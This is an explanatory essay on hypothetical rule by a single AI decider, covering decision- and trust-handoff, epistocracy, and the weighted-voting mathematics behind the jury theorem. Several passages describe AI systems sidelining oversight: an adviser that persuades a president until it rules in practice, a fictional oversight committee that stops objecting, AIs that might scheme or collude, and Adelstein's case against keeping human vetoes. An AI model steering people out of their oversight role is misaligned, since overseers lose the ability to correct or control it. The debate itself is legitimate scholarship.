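# Rule by a single highly capable AI decider

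## What it means for one AI system to decide for everyone

Rule by a single AI decider is a hypothetical form of government in which one artificial intelligence (AI) system makes a whole society's collective decisions. Political philosophers have asked since Plato whether the wisest should govern. A related result in voting theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a group should combine its members' votes, is that a group that wants to be right as often as possible should sometimes follow its best judge and ignore everyone else. An AI system that judged public questions much better than any person would be an obvious candidate for that role.

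An AI decider is a single AI system whose output settles a collective decision, either because the law makes that output binding or because people always follow it. An obscure program would be an AI decider if every recommendation it made became policy. Albania's government gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025, but a title alone does not make a system an AI decider.

### Advisers, rival systems and rulers with AI tools

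An AI adviser produces an analysis or a recommendation, which a person or an assembly weighs and may reject. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) argues that algorithms should assist political decision-makers without replacing them, because sovereignty belongs to the people and so the final decision stays with them, however much data the machines process.

A society might also rely on several AI systems, built by different companies, that check or outvote one another. None of these is an AI decider, because no single system's output settles the matter. But a thousand copies of one system that reason identically from the same information will all give the same answer, so they amount to one judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) says the same of human voters in a group without any diversity, whose judgments coincide, so they are all right or all wrong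 together.

A human ruler can also use AI to govern. Tagiew (2020), in *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like*, describes an "algorithm dictatorship" in which software runs the state but the dictator sets the goals. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* likewise treats AI as a technology that adds to the power of whoever uses it, whether a judge, a legislator or a government agency. In these cases a person still rules, though less clearly so when the ruler's instructions are vague. A dictator who orders the system to raise crop yields in the north by a tenth has kept the decision about what matters, whereas one who orders it to make the country flourish, and accepts whatever follows, has left nearly every real decision to the system.

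Algocracy is a broader term for rule by algorithms that structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. Tagiew credits A. Aneesh with introducing the term in 2006. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher explains that, in Aneesh's usage, prices constrain what people do in a market, laws and regulations constrain them in a bureaucracy, and algorithms constrain them in an algocracy. Danaher is writing about ordinary government software and expressly excludes machines that seize power for their own ends. A tax office that lets a program choose whom to audit is already something of an algocracy.

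Danaher also borrows a scale from the debate about military drones. With a human "in the loop", the tax program selects people to audit only when an official asks it to. With a human "on the loop", it issues recommendations or even summonses unprompted, and officials choose whether to carry them out. With humans "out of the loop", the machines do everything. A single system that made all public decisions with humans out of the loop would clearly be an AI decider. A system with humans on the loop is harder to classify, because it depends on whether the officials ever refuse, and Danaher notes that they may be poorly equipped to second-guess a system whose reasoning nobody can put into human terms.

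### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, distinguishes two kinds of handoff in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (March 2026). In a decision-handoff, people let AI systems make decisions autonomously, or effectively so, as when a human stays formally involved but does whatever the AI recommends. In a trust-handoff, people put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm and rely on the systems not to do it. Both can happen on a small scale. A programmer who lets an AI write most of a codebase has made a trust-handoff if the AI could plant security holes that the programmer would never notice. If the programmer also stops choosing how to organise the files and accepts each suggestion with a keystroke, the programmer has made a decision-handoff too.

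Kokotajlo's test for a decision-handoff is whose mind an outsider would study to predict what happens. If a child king trusts a Grand Vizier to manage the kingdom, the king's word is still law. But an outsider predicting whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and can mostly ignore the king's.

An AI system that only advises an elected president could come to rule in practice, without anyone being able to say when the change happened. Suppose the system sends the president a hundred recommendations a year on budgets, appointments and treaties. In the first year the president rejects ten of them. Each time, the system explains why the rejection was a mistake, and the president comes to agree. By the fourth year the president rejects none, and the staff have stopped drafting alternatives. No law has changed, and an order still needs the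 president's signature, which the president could withhold. But anyone who wanted to forecast next year's tax policy would now study the system.

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes an army of superintelligent AIs called Safer-4. In one of the forecast's endings, Safer-4 has negotiated a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart by July 2028. Safer-4 obeys a human Oversight Committee, but the committee has stopped raising objections because its members ended up persuaded each time that they had been wrong.

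A perfect record of approval does not prove that a handoff has taken place. A president who studied all hundred recommendations and found each of them sound would leave the same record as one who signed them unread. A president who would have signed even if the system had recommended the opposite has stopped deciding. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a president would have done so, and the president may not know either. A reader's comment under Kokotajlo's post notes that a president might also make every decision personally but base all of them on briefings that an AI wrote, which the commenter calls "decision handoff in disguise".

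This kind of reliance also changes how people regard the system. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that when people use AI for consequential decisions such as credit scoring, hiring and medical diagnosis, they implicitly transfer legitimacy to it because they accept its outputs as objective and rational. If that is right, the president's habit of relying on the system could come to look like the system's right to decide, although no one voted to give it that right.

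People can trust an AI system without letting it make their decisions. Kokotajlo compares the choice to a nonprofit's board hiring a chief executive. The board may be certain that a candidate will never lie to it, scheme against it or resist dismissal, and still reject the candidate because their values or appetite for risk would take the organisation somewhere the board does not want to go. An AI system could likewise be trustworthy and still be the wrong one to put in charge. Kokotajlo thinks the reverse is also possible, with AIs making all the important decisions while other AIs and human monitors guard them so well that they could not take over if they tried, but finds it hard to picture. An AI decider for a whole society would therefore almost certainly involve handing over both trust and decisions.

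The AI Futures Project predicts that powerful people will hand over trust to AI too early, while the risks are still high, and hand over decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop long after that person mostly slows things down. So Kokotajlo thinks that whether the drift from advice to rule is harmful depends on which system is gaining the power and how good its decisions are.

Some readers found the distinction between trust-handoff and decision-handoff unclear. One objected that a company's employees could wreck the firm if they all decided to, yet nobody would say the shareholders had handed over trust, since the employees have every incentive to keep the company going. This is a problem for trust-handoff, which depends on what a system could do and so gives an observer little to measure. Decision-handoff is less vulnerable to the objection because an observer can at least use the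 prediction test to identify whose thinking to study. Either kind of handoff could be temporary. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that AIs are likely enough to hand power back, for instance after achieving limited goals, that people should not dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime.

### Philosopher kings and epistocracy

In the oldest version of the idea, the decider is human. In Plato's *The Republic*, Socrates says that cities will have no rest from their evils "until philosophers are kings", or until existing kings acquire the spirit and power of philosophy. He defends the claim with a parable about a ship whose sailors quarrel over who should steer, although none of them has learned navigation and all of them deny that anyone can teach it. They consider the true pilot, who has studied the seasons, the sky, the stars and the winds, a useless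 star-gazer.

Plato says the philosophers who rule must hate falsehood, be just, and have as much experience as other people, as well as having knowledge. He gives two routes to such rule: philosophers become kings, or kings become philosophers. On both routes, the ruler ends up with the understanding. A president who signs an AI system's recommendations without following the reasons for them has taken neither route.

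Political philosophers now use the term epistocracy, from the Greek word for knowledge, for rule by those who are more likely to decide correctly. Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, describes it as rule by "the knowers" and assumes, for the sake of argument, that they would do what they thought best for everyone. He needs the assumption because a person can know what is best and still not do it. Epistocracy comes in degrees. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, wanted every citizen to have at least one vote and the highly educated to have several. A defender of epistocracy on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016) insists that it requires neither philosopher kings nor a small band of experts with total power. An AI decider is much closer to those last two forms of rule.

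In Estlund's reconstruction, Aristotle answered Plato that even if one citizen is wiser than any other, that citizen should not necessarily decide alone, because decisions might be better if the next wisest joined in. The top scorer on a college entrance test would do worse alone than a team of the top several scorers, even though each new member lowers the team's average ability. Aristotle allowed one exception, which was that someone ought to rule if they were so much wiser than everyone else that consulting others would bring no gain and much loss.

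The case for an AI decider depends on that exception. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* includes it in the definition of AI epistocracy, which is rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, "individually or collectively". The idea has defenders today, including a writer in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought who wants to hand difficult moral decisions to philosophically reflective AIs.

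### Competence, majorities and the best judge

Voting theory measures how wise a judge is by its competence, which is the probability that it picks the better of two options on a given kind of question. A competence of one half is no better than tossing a coin. The same AI system might have a competence of 0.95 on flood defences and 0.6 on criminal sentencing. Competence measures what the judge picks rather than what it knows, so an AI system that could identify the better option but recommended the worse one would count as wrong.

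All this presupposes that one option really is better. *Which rule is better* (Nitzan, 2009) assumes that people want the same things and differ only in their skill at choosing. If citizens want different things, they have to settle what "better" means before anyone's competence has a value.

Under simple majority rule, every vote counts the same. The classic argument for it is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. Suppose a group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose also that each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that whether one member is right is independent of whether the others are. Then the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows (keeping its size odd to avoid ties) and approaches certainty as the size increases without limit.

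If voters decide independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote among five is right about 68 per cent of the time, and among 101 about 98 per cent. Real voters share newspapers, schools and prejudices, so their errors are not independent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it untenable to conclude that huge electorates are nearly infallible. The assumption that matters most for an AI decider is that all voters are equally competent. Without it, adding voters can make the group less accurate. If one judge is right 90 per cent of the time and two others are each right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among the three, voting independently, is right about 79 per cent of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone.

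Expert rule means following the most competent judge and ignoring all other votes. *Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules* (Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir, 2008) places it at one extreme of a family of rules that give each vote a weight, with simple majority rule at the other. (For independent judges, the most accurate weights are the log-odds of their competence.) In a committee of five where each member has one vote, any three members can outvote the best judge. If the best judge has three votes and the others have one each, the other four must all agree to overrule that judge. Under expert rule, the other four have zero weight, so they cannot overrule the best judge even if they all agree.

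Rule by a single AI system is the extreme case of expert rule, because the group is a whole society and millions of votes have a weight of zero. The gap in competence between the system and everyone else might also be far wider than any gap between people, which would make Aristotle's exception matter in practice. The system would still be fallible, and Berend and colleagues keep every competence in their model below one. When the system picks the worse option, the society follows it even if every adult in the country favours the better one.

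## The argument for handing decisions to the AI

A society that follows its AI system even when every adult disagrees needs a strong reason for doing so. The argument for such rule has six premises:

1. Political questions have better and worse answers.
2. The AI finds the better answers more often than any person does, and more often than any vote of people does.
3. The gap is so large that adding human votes to the AI's judgment would not make decisions more accurate.
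4. People can know all this before they hand over power.
5. The AI's failures are rare, or society can recover from them.
6. Whoever decides best should decide.

Premise 6 is a moral claim, so measuring the AI's accuracy cannot establish it. Premise 1 is also philosophical, although a society can avoid the hardest part of it by agreeing on its goals and then asking only which policy serves them best. Premises 2, 4 and 5 are empirical, because they concern how often the system is right, what tests can reveal about it and how it breaks down. Premise 3 is partly mathematical. Given each judge's competence and how much the judges' errors coincide, one can calculate whether more votes would help, but those numbers have to come from observation.

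Premise 1 cannot fail alone, because if neither of two tax policies is better, no judge can be good at finding the better one. But premise 3 can be false while premise 2 is true, because an AI can be the best judge in the country while human votes still add something. Suppose an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, three people are each right 70 per cent of the time, and all four judge independently. The AI is more accurate than each person and than a majority vote among the three, which is right about 78 per cent of the time. Yet a society that followed the AI except when all three people opposed it would be right about 85 per cent of the time.

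The AI might also be the best judge without anyone being able to establish that it is. A society that handed it power would then be gambling, even if the result was good. Or the AI might be right 999 times in 1,000 and make its one mistake about a nuclear launch, since competence is measured by how many decisions are right, regardless of what is at stake in them. Premise 6 can fail even if everything else is true. Estlund grants that political questions have right answers and that some people know them better than others, but denies that this knowledge gives anyone authority.

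The argument works only if all six premises are true. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is about 26 per cent.

### Impartiality, incorruptibility, speed and consistency

The older case for AI rule starts from the faults of human rulers. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, collects the usual complaints that people pursue their own interests even when their job is to pursue the public's, and that they are limited in how much they can do and how well. He proposes that a society first work out its fundamental moral values, then judge policies by those values and carry out the best ones. AI might be better than people at finding those policies. One of his examples is the "AI Economist", a proposal to use simulated economies to design taxes that both raise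 productivity and reduce inequality.

Sætra assumes that such systems will work on a large scale and asks what would follow politically. He also leaves people to set society's goals, which makes premise 1 easier to accept but limits what the AI can decide. The limit is blurry, as he recognises when he says that technical issues are political too. If a government tells a system to shorten hospital waiting times, for example, the system may still have to decide whose local hospital closes.

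Impartiality is perhaps the most attractive of the practical claims. A common objection to giving educated people more votes is that they come disproportionately from certain social groups and may favour those groups. Sætra discusses this under the heading "technocrats are people, too". The objection looks much weaker against a machine, which has no social class or relatives to favour. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* goes further and argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by AI.

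But a system without personal interests can still be biased. Sætra accepts that human prejudices often reappear in algorithms, but says the fair comparison is with the prejudices of the officials the algorithms would replace. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) objects that an AI detects more than people do only where its training data and objective direct it. A system that plans clinics from patient records will have little information about people who never manage to see a doctor, so it may leave them without a clinic.

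Albania's government claimed that an AI would be incorruptible when it put a system called Diella in charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. According to Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* (2025), the new minister would be immune to bribes, threats and attempts to curry favour. DW quotes the prime minister, Edi Rama, promising that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". According to *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump, the government also wanted Diella to assess each bid independently and objectively, and to make procurement faster and more transparent.

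A program has no use for a bribe, which closes one route to corruption but leaves others open. Tagiew points out that algorithms have no goals except those that engineers give them, that only a small group of people will be competent to build and maintain them, and that rich people may end up commanding the engineers. He also describes collusion, which better software cannot fix. In a Vickrey auction, bidders submit sealed bids and the winner pays the second-highest price. The seller gets the best result only if the bidders do not see one another's bids or talk to one another. A computer can run such an auction flawlessly, but it cannot stop the bidders from agreeing on their bids beforehand. An incorruptible minister for procurement would face the same problem if building firms agreed to take turns winning contracts.

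The case for speed is simpler. In Germany, Tagiew writes, a landlord may take legal action once a tenant owes two months' rent, but the authorities can take more than a year to carry out the eviction. Small landlords cannot easily absorb the loss, so they avoid tenants with poor credit scores, who then have fewer homes to choose from. He suggests that algorithms could enforce such rules and keep adjusting them as the economy changes. But speed is an advantage only if the decision is good, and the delay may benefit the tenant.

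Handing decisions to an AI could make them more consistent. Lawfare, introducing an interview with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein about his book *Imperfect Oracle*, describes AI as able to eliminate bias and "noise" in human decisions, though unable to predict revolutions or cultural hits. Noise is unwanted variation, as when ten officials give different answers to the same asylum application, so that some of them must be wrong. A single program would give the same answer every time, which is an improvement if the answer is right. If it is wrong, the program repeats the mistake across the whole country.

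Human experts have long offered much of this too. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a chapter by Bertsou and colleagues, who find that rule by experts and rule by AI both promise efficient, evidence-based decisions, but that AI can make those decisions harder to understand and question. The practical case therefore gives some support to premise 2, at least for routine administration, but much less to premise 3, because an honest and tireless official might still decide better after hearing from the public.

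### Adelstein's case for morally reflective AIs

Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy graduate who was a visiting scholar at Forethought from February to July 2026, makes a much more ambitious case in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), which he wrote as Bentham's Bulldog. He argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He would hand these decisions only to AIs that reason carefully about ethics and change their values when they find good reason to.

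Adelstein expects such AIs to surpass people in virtue, intellect and speed. Evolution was not directed at making humans good, but developers can try to make an AI compassionate and honest, so he sees no comparable limit on how virtuous an AI could become. He already finds AI models nicer and more reflective than people. He suspects he would generally prefer the decisions of Anthropic's model Claude to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to be president. He also thinks a world with superintelligent AI will face some problems that are too hard for people, such as dividing up the resources of space, and some that move too fast for them.

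Most of Adelstein's argument concerns moral error. Past societies tortured prisoners and oppressed people for their race, sex or religion, and he thinks it would be very suspicious if ours were the first to make no comparable mistake. He suggests we may be making one now by ignoring the suffering of wild animals, and may make a far larger one later by mistreating digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers.

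He also believes that a future can miss almost everything of value without containing any atrocity. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether it is good to create additional people whose lives are only just happy. Under totalism, which judges a population by its total welfare, a universe full of such lives could be close to ideal. Under a critical-level view, which counts an extra life as good only if its welfare passes some threshold, the same universe could be worse than an empty one. Adelstein guesses that a world run on a reasonable compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a world guided by no particular moral theory would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. He expects continued human control to lead to the last of these. If he is right, human control would lose more than 99 per cent of the future's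 potential value, but a reader who does not share his guesses will find the case for handoff much less urgent.

In a follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog estimates about a 60 per cent chance that AIs could, at least in principle, get the important moral questions right. Even if they could not, he thinks they would probably come closer than humans. If there are no right answers, he wants the AI to act as a parliament of the views people would hold after ideal reflection. If half of humanity would end up as totalists, for example, totalism would get half the seats.

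Adelstein sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions. People need strong evidence that the AIs are aligned, meaning here that they are not secretly scheming. The evidence might be good behaviour in important situations where the AIs could have misbehaved, or research that reads their motives from their internal workings. The AIs must be good at philosophy and want to find moral truths, and they must not want to fix their current values in place permanently. They need stable preferences, which he says current models lack. They must be intelligent enough for the decisions they are given, and immensely superior to humans before they take over most decisions. They also need a track record, first in lower-stakes work such as running a company, and then while people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with them.

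### Why he rejects human control and mixed systems

Adelstein doubts that humans could stay in charge for ever, since holding on to power against far more capable AIs would take extraordinary coordination. He also argues that human control would not preserve today's values. Over long periods, he says, values either drift or someone locks them in, and locking them in would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on every later society. If values will drift anyway, he would rather have careful moral reasoning guide them than leave them to evolve towards whatever spreads best.

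Adelstein answers the complaint that handoff would disenfranchise humans by saying that excluding digital minds from politics could disenfranchise far more beings. He also offers a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. He is fairly tentative about premise 6. He finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only because of its results, and notes that few people object to denying children the vote.

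Adelstein accepts the mixed system many people would prefer, in which humans take advice from AI and keep the final say, but only as a temporary stage. He compares keeping a human veto after that stage to letting a complete amateur veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. Carlsen is nearly always right when the two disagree, so the veto makes the play worse. He adds that human advisers and officials would tend to accept the corrections they already half agreed with and to reject the ones that mattered most. For example, a government might take an AI's advice on pensions and ignore its advice on wild animals. Human approval would also slow down urgent decisions.

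The chess comparison supports premise 3 only when the gap in skill is very wide. Adelstein says that for a time a human working with a chess engine could beat a stronger engine playing alone, and he expects a similar period in government. A veto is also a crude way to use an amateur's judgment, because it gives the weaker player the last word on every move. So the comparison does not show that human opinions would be useless if they were given only a little weight.

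### One AI or many

Adelstein mostly argues for rule by many AIs. One of the political forms he finds most promising is giving economic and political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they would make nearly all decisions under ordinary liberal principles. Handoff could also happen gradually, as AIs took on more decisions, or through a deal between factions that each expected the AIs to side with them. He thinks even a gradual handoff would involve some deliberate steps, such as giving AIs control of the legal system. He comes closest to a single AI decider in an interview with Forethought, which covers the possibility of electing AI representatives, including a "President Claude".

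Adelstein's safeguards also depend on having several AI systems. He suggests that governments could require the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree on a plan before it goes ahead, while human and AI investigators check for collusion. This is meant to stop a company or government from building an AI that serves its own interests. His arguments from virtue, intellect and speed would apply equally to a single AI, but a society with only one would lack this protection.

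### Which premises his critics attack

Readers of Forethought's newsletter objected to nearly every stage of the argument. One challenged premise 1 by asking Adelstein to name the most recently discovered moral truth and give evidence that it is true. The same reader doubted that an AI could fall back on a compromise between human values, because nobody has good data on what those values are. As an example, the reader had voted for Brexit, and other people kept explaining why and were always wrong. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* predicts that AIs would interview people about their values after a handoff, which might supply some of the missing data, but that finding a consensus would be "a complete mess".

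Another reader of Forethought's newsletter questioned premise 2, asking how an AI could value life properly when it has no body and does not risk extinction. This reader distrusts the moral reasoning of people who have spent their lives in an affluent bubble for the same reason. Adelstein answered that he supports handing over power only if people have guarantees that the AI can reason morally. His answer relies heavily on premise 4, which several critics think is the weakest part of his argument. One of them doubts that anyone could verify that alignment is solved "robustly, forever", and a commenter on his follow-up in Forethought's newsletter questions whether skill on questions with checkable answers would carry over to moral ones.

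The longest exchange in Forethought's comments concerned premise 5. A critic argued that states and powerful companies can control an AI far more completely than anyone can control a person, because they can rewrite its entire mind, and that whoever captured a ruling AI would capture every institution at once. Adelstein replied that an AI controlled by a giant corporation would presumably not be virtuous, so it would not be the kind he wants in charge. The critic answered that a company could build a virtuous AI to encourage the handoff and then seize control of it. That seems right, so Adelstein's conditions would have to cover who can alter the AI after the handoff as well as what the AI is like beforehand.

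A comment under *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* warns that people could gradually lose the ability to govern while their institutions formally stayed intact. Officials who only review an AI's proposals get no practice drafting their own, and the better the AI performs, the less anyone notices the loss. Adelstein would like an early handoff to be reversible, but people who no longer know how to govern would gain little from a legal right to take back power.

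One reader of Forethought's newsletter asked an AI system to criticise the essay and posted the result. The criticism included an objection to premise 6, that people have legitimate interests in autonomy and dignity however good the decisions are. Another reader thought that people might live more freely under a benevolent "Emperor Claudius" than they do now, since most have no real political power today. But this reader also warned that humans might not notice any difference between rule by one enlightened AI and a republic in which 99 per cent of voters were digital. A reply suggested that the republic's results might at least vary less, provided the AIs were not all clones.

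## When the best judge should outweigh all the others together

Adelstein's chess comparison left open whether the weaker judge should have a small say, rather than a veto or no say at all. Voting theorists have an exact answer for a simple case. A group of judges must choose between two options. Before anyone votes, each option is equally likely to be the better one, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. The group knows how competent each judge is, and the judges err independently. Each judge's vote then has an ideal weight, and premise 3 is true if the AI's weight is at least as large as everyone else's combined.

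### The most accurate way to count unequal votes

In the earlier example, an AI is right 80 per cent of the time and three people are each right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose the AI votes to build a dam and all three people vote against it. If the dam is the better option, the AI is right and all three people are wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.0216. If the dam is the worse option, the AI is wrong and all three people are right, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.0686. Building and not building were equally likely to be the better option before the vote, so the dam is now about three times as likely to be the worse option as the better one, and the society should not build it.

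The same comparison works for any pattern of votes. For each option, multiply together the competence p of every judge who favours it and the error probability 1 − p of every judge who opposes it, then choose the option with the larger product. No other rule can be more accurate, because this one picks the likelier option however the votes fall. Dividing one product by the other shows that an option should win when

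product of p/(1 − p) over its supporters > product of p/(1 − p) over its opponents.

The quantity p/(1 − p) is a judge's odds of being right. The AI's odds are 4 to 1, and the three people's odds multiply to 12.7 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each judge gets a weight of

w = ln(p/(1 − p))

and the option with the greater total weight wins. In the dam example, the AI has a weight of 1.39 and each person has 0.85. Three people outweigh the AI, but two cannot if the third sides with it.

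Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, presented a version that Shapley had proved in 1979, and noted that researchers in pattern recognition already knew the mathematics. (Their printed weights are less than half the size of those given here, because they used logarithms to base ten while labelling them natural logarithms. The base makes no difference to who wins.)

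A judge who does no better than a coin toss has a weight of zero. A judge who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so the group should count that judge's vote for the other side. This would be offensive in an election but makes sense for instruments, such as the spacecraft sensor in Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei's *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2025), which has drifted so far that it is reliably wrong. A judge's weight grows without limit as competence approaches one, so an infallible judge would outweigh any number of fallible ones.

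Even much weaker judges can help by breaking ties. Shapley and Grofman describe a group in which two members are right 90 per cent of the time and three are right 60 per cent of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7 per cent of the time, less often than either of the best two alone. The most accurate rule is to follow the best two when they agree and let the other three break the tie when they don't, which gives the right answer 92.7 per cent of the time.

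### When one judge should decide alone

Expert rule faces its hardest test when everyone else unanimously opposes the best judge. If the group should follow the best judge even then, it should do so in every easier case too. So expert rule is the most accurate rule exactly when

weight of the best judge ≥ sum of the weights of all the others.

(This assumes that nobody has a competence below one half. *Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules* establishes the exact conditions for expert rule and several related rules.)

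Whether the best judge should decide alone therefore depends on the rest of the group. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three judges have competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The two weaker judges have a combined weight of 0.61, which is less than the best judge's 0.85, so the best judge should decide alone. If the weakest judge improves from 0.55 to 0.65, the combined weight rises to 1.02 and simple majority becomes the best rule. It is right about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the best judge alone. In the same way, a society could weaken the case for its AI decider by educating its citizens.

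New members can have the same effect. Abramowitz and colleagues describe five experts with competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The best expert has a weight of 2.20 and the others have a combined weight of 2.06, so the best expert should decide alone. That expert will be right 90 per cent of the time, against 82 per cent for a simple majority. Adding a sixth expert with a competence of 0.6 would raise the others' combined weight to 2.47, and their view should then prevail if all five disagreed with the best expert.

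### An AI at 0.99 against people at 0.55

Suppose the AI is right 99 per cent of the time and each person only 55 per cent of the time. The AI's weight is ln(99), or 4.60, and each person's is 0.20. If 22 people unanimously oppose the AI, their combined weight is 4.41 and the group should still follow the AI. If 23 people oppose it, their combined weight is 4.62 and the group should follow them. Both cases are close, since the AI has about a 55 per cent chance of being right against 22 people and slightly under 50 per cent against 23.

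In a larger group, people will disagree with one another, and those who agree with the AI cancel out an equal number who do not, so only the size of the lead matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example with 14 independent advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they split eight to six, the majority has an 84.5 per cent chance of being right, the same as if only two advisers had voted and both had agreed. So the AI should lose whenever its opponents outnumber its human supporters by at least 23. A vote of 512 to 489 against the AI would be enough among 1,001 people, as would a vote of 500,012 to 499,989 among 1,000,001.

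An AI that made far fewer mistakes would need a larger lead against it, but not a much larger one:

| AI's competence | AI's weight | Lead needed if people are at 0.51 | Lead needed if people are at 0.55 | Lead needed if people are at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 55 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 115 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 173 | 35 | 18 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 231 | 46 | 23 |

Each time the AI's error rate falls by a factor of ten, its weight rises by only about 2.3, enough to outweigh 11 or 12 more people who are each right 55% of the time. To deserve more weight than 100 such people combined, the AI could make no more than about one mistake in 520 million decisions.

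A simple majority of 23 people who vote independently, each with a 55 per cent chance of being right, is correct only about 69 per cent of the time, which is less accurate than the AI. Their answer is as reliable as the AI's only when all 23 agree, which happens on about one question in a million. A simple majority needs about 540 people to be right 99 per cent of the time, and about 950 to match an AI that is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

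Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, concludes from Condorcet's theorem that a large enough crowd of independent voters, each only slightly better than a coin toss, will outperform any finite group of deciders that doesn't include an infallible one. But the crowd may have to be very large. Matching an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time would take about 13,500 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time. If each were right 50.01 per cent of the time, it would take about 135 million, which is more people than most countries have.

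If a million people vote independently and each is right with probability 0.55, the correct side wins by about 100,000 votes on average. The AI's vote, which is worth just under 23 ordinary ones, would almost never change the result. Berend and colleagues prove that when one judge has extra votes and everyone else has one each, the group's accuracy falls steadily as the number of extra votes moves away from the best value in either direction. Making the AI a dictator over this electorate would therefore be the least accurate way to give it more votes than its accuracy justifies.

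### Judges whose competence is a matter of chance

A committee may know which member is best without knowing how good anyone is. Mathematicians have asked how often expert rule, which follows the best judge alone, would be the most accurate rule if competence were drawn at random. In the standard version, each judge's chance of being right is equally likely to fall anywhere between one half and one. *Expert Rule Versus Majority Rule Under Partial Information, II* (Berend and Sapir, 2002) reports simulations by Nitzan and Paroush for five judges, in which expert rule is optimal with a probability of 0.199 and simple majority with a probability of 0.022. The rule most often optimal, with a probability of 0.229, gives the best judge two votes, the next three judges one vote each, and the weakest judge none.

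The probability that expert rule is optimal falls quickly as the group grows, even though these figures seem to favour it. Sapir (1998), in *The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules under Exponentially Distributed Competence*, derived this probability exactly for judges whose log-odds weights follow an exponential distribution, so that low weights are common and high ones rare. For n judges it is n/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 0.31 for five judges, 0.035 for nine, and about one in 18 million for thirty.

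Berend and Sapir (2006) warn in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability* that a rule that is more often optimal is not necessarily more accurate. Expert rule is optimal only if the group should follow the best judge even when everyone else disagrees, and simple majority is optimal only if the group should follow the majority even when the weaker members outvote the stronger ones by a single vote. Neither case comes up often. For nine judges with evenly spread competences, their formulas give expert rule about a 0.9 per cent chance of being optimal and simple majority at most a 0.02 per cent chance. Yet on average the best of the nine would be right 95.0 per cent of the time and a simple majority 95.1 per cent, and the majority's lead is larger with eleven judges.

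Ideal weights matter most when judges differ greatly in accuracy. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a paper on combining the verdicts of several AI judges, shows that when all the judges are only slightly better than chance, the advantage of log-odds weights over equal votes grows with the variance in the judges' accuracy. Shapley and Grofman note that a simple majority may be nearly optimal in large groups.

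A defender of AI rule could reply that a brilliant machine among ordinary citizens differs greatly from a committee with evenly spread competences. Berend and Sapir also studied groups in which nearly everyone is right about half the time and a few members are excellent. In their most lopsided case, where the average competence is about 0.52, expert rule was optimal 79 per cent of the time among fifteen judges. They later proved that for some distributions of competence, the probability that expert rule is optimal approaches one as the group grows. But those distributions are so lopsided that each larger group tends to contain a best judge who outweighs everyone else. A single AI's weight stays fixed, while each added citizen who is right more than half the time increases the combined weight of the others.

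### What carries over to an AI decider

The theorem applies to machines as well as people, because it depends only on how often each judge is right and on whether their errors are independent. But a real AI decider would violate several of the theorem's assumptions.

Abramowitz and colleagues call it "highly unrealistic" to assume that anyone knows each judge's exact competence, but rough estimates can still work well in a small group. In their five-expert example, a chair who is right only 60 per cent of the time estimates each expert's competence by how often the expert and the chair would agree. The chair gives the best expert too little weight, so the other four can overrule that expert if they all agree, but the group is still right 89.8 per cent of the time instead of 90. In a large electorate whose members vote independently, the AI's exact competence would matter even less, since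 a lead of thousands of votes would defeat it whether it deserved 11 votes or 46. The difficulty of measuring the AI's competence and the chance of tampering matter more when the people's combined weight is close to the AI's.

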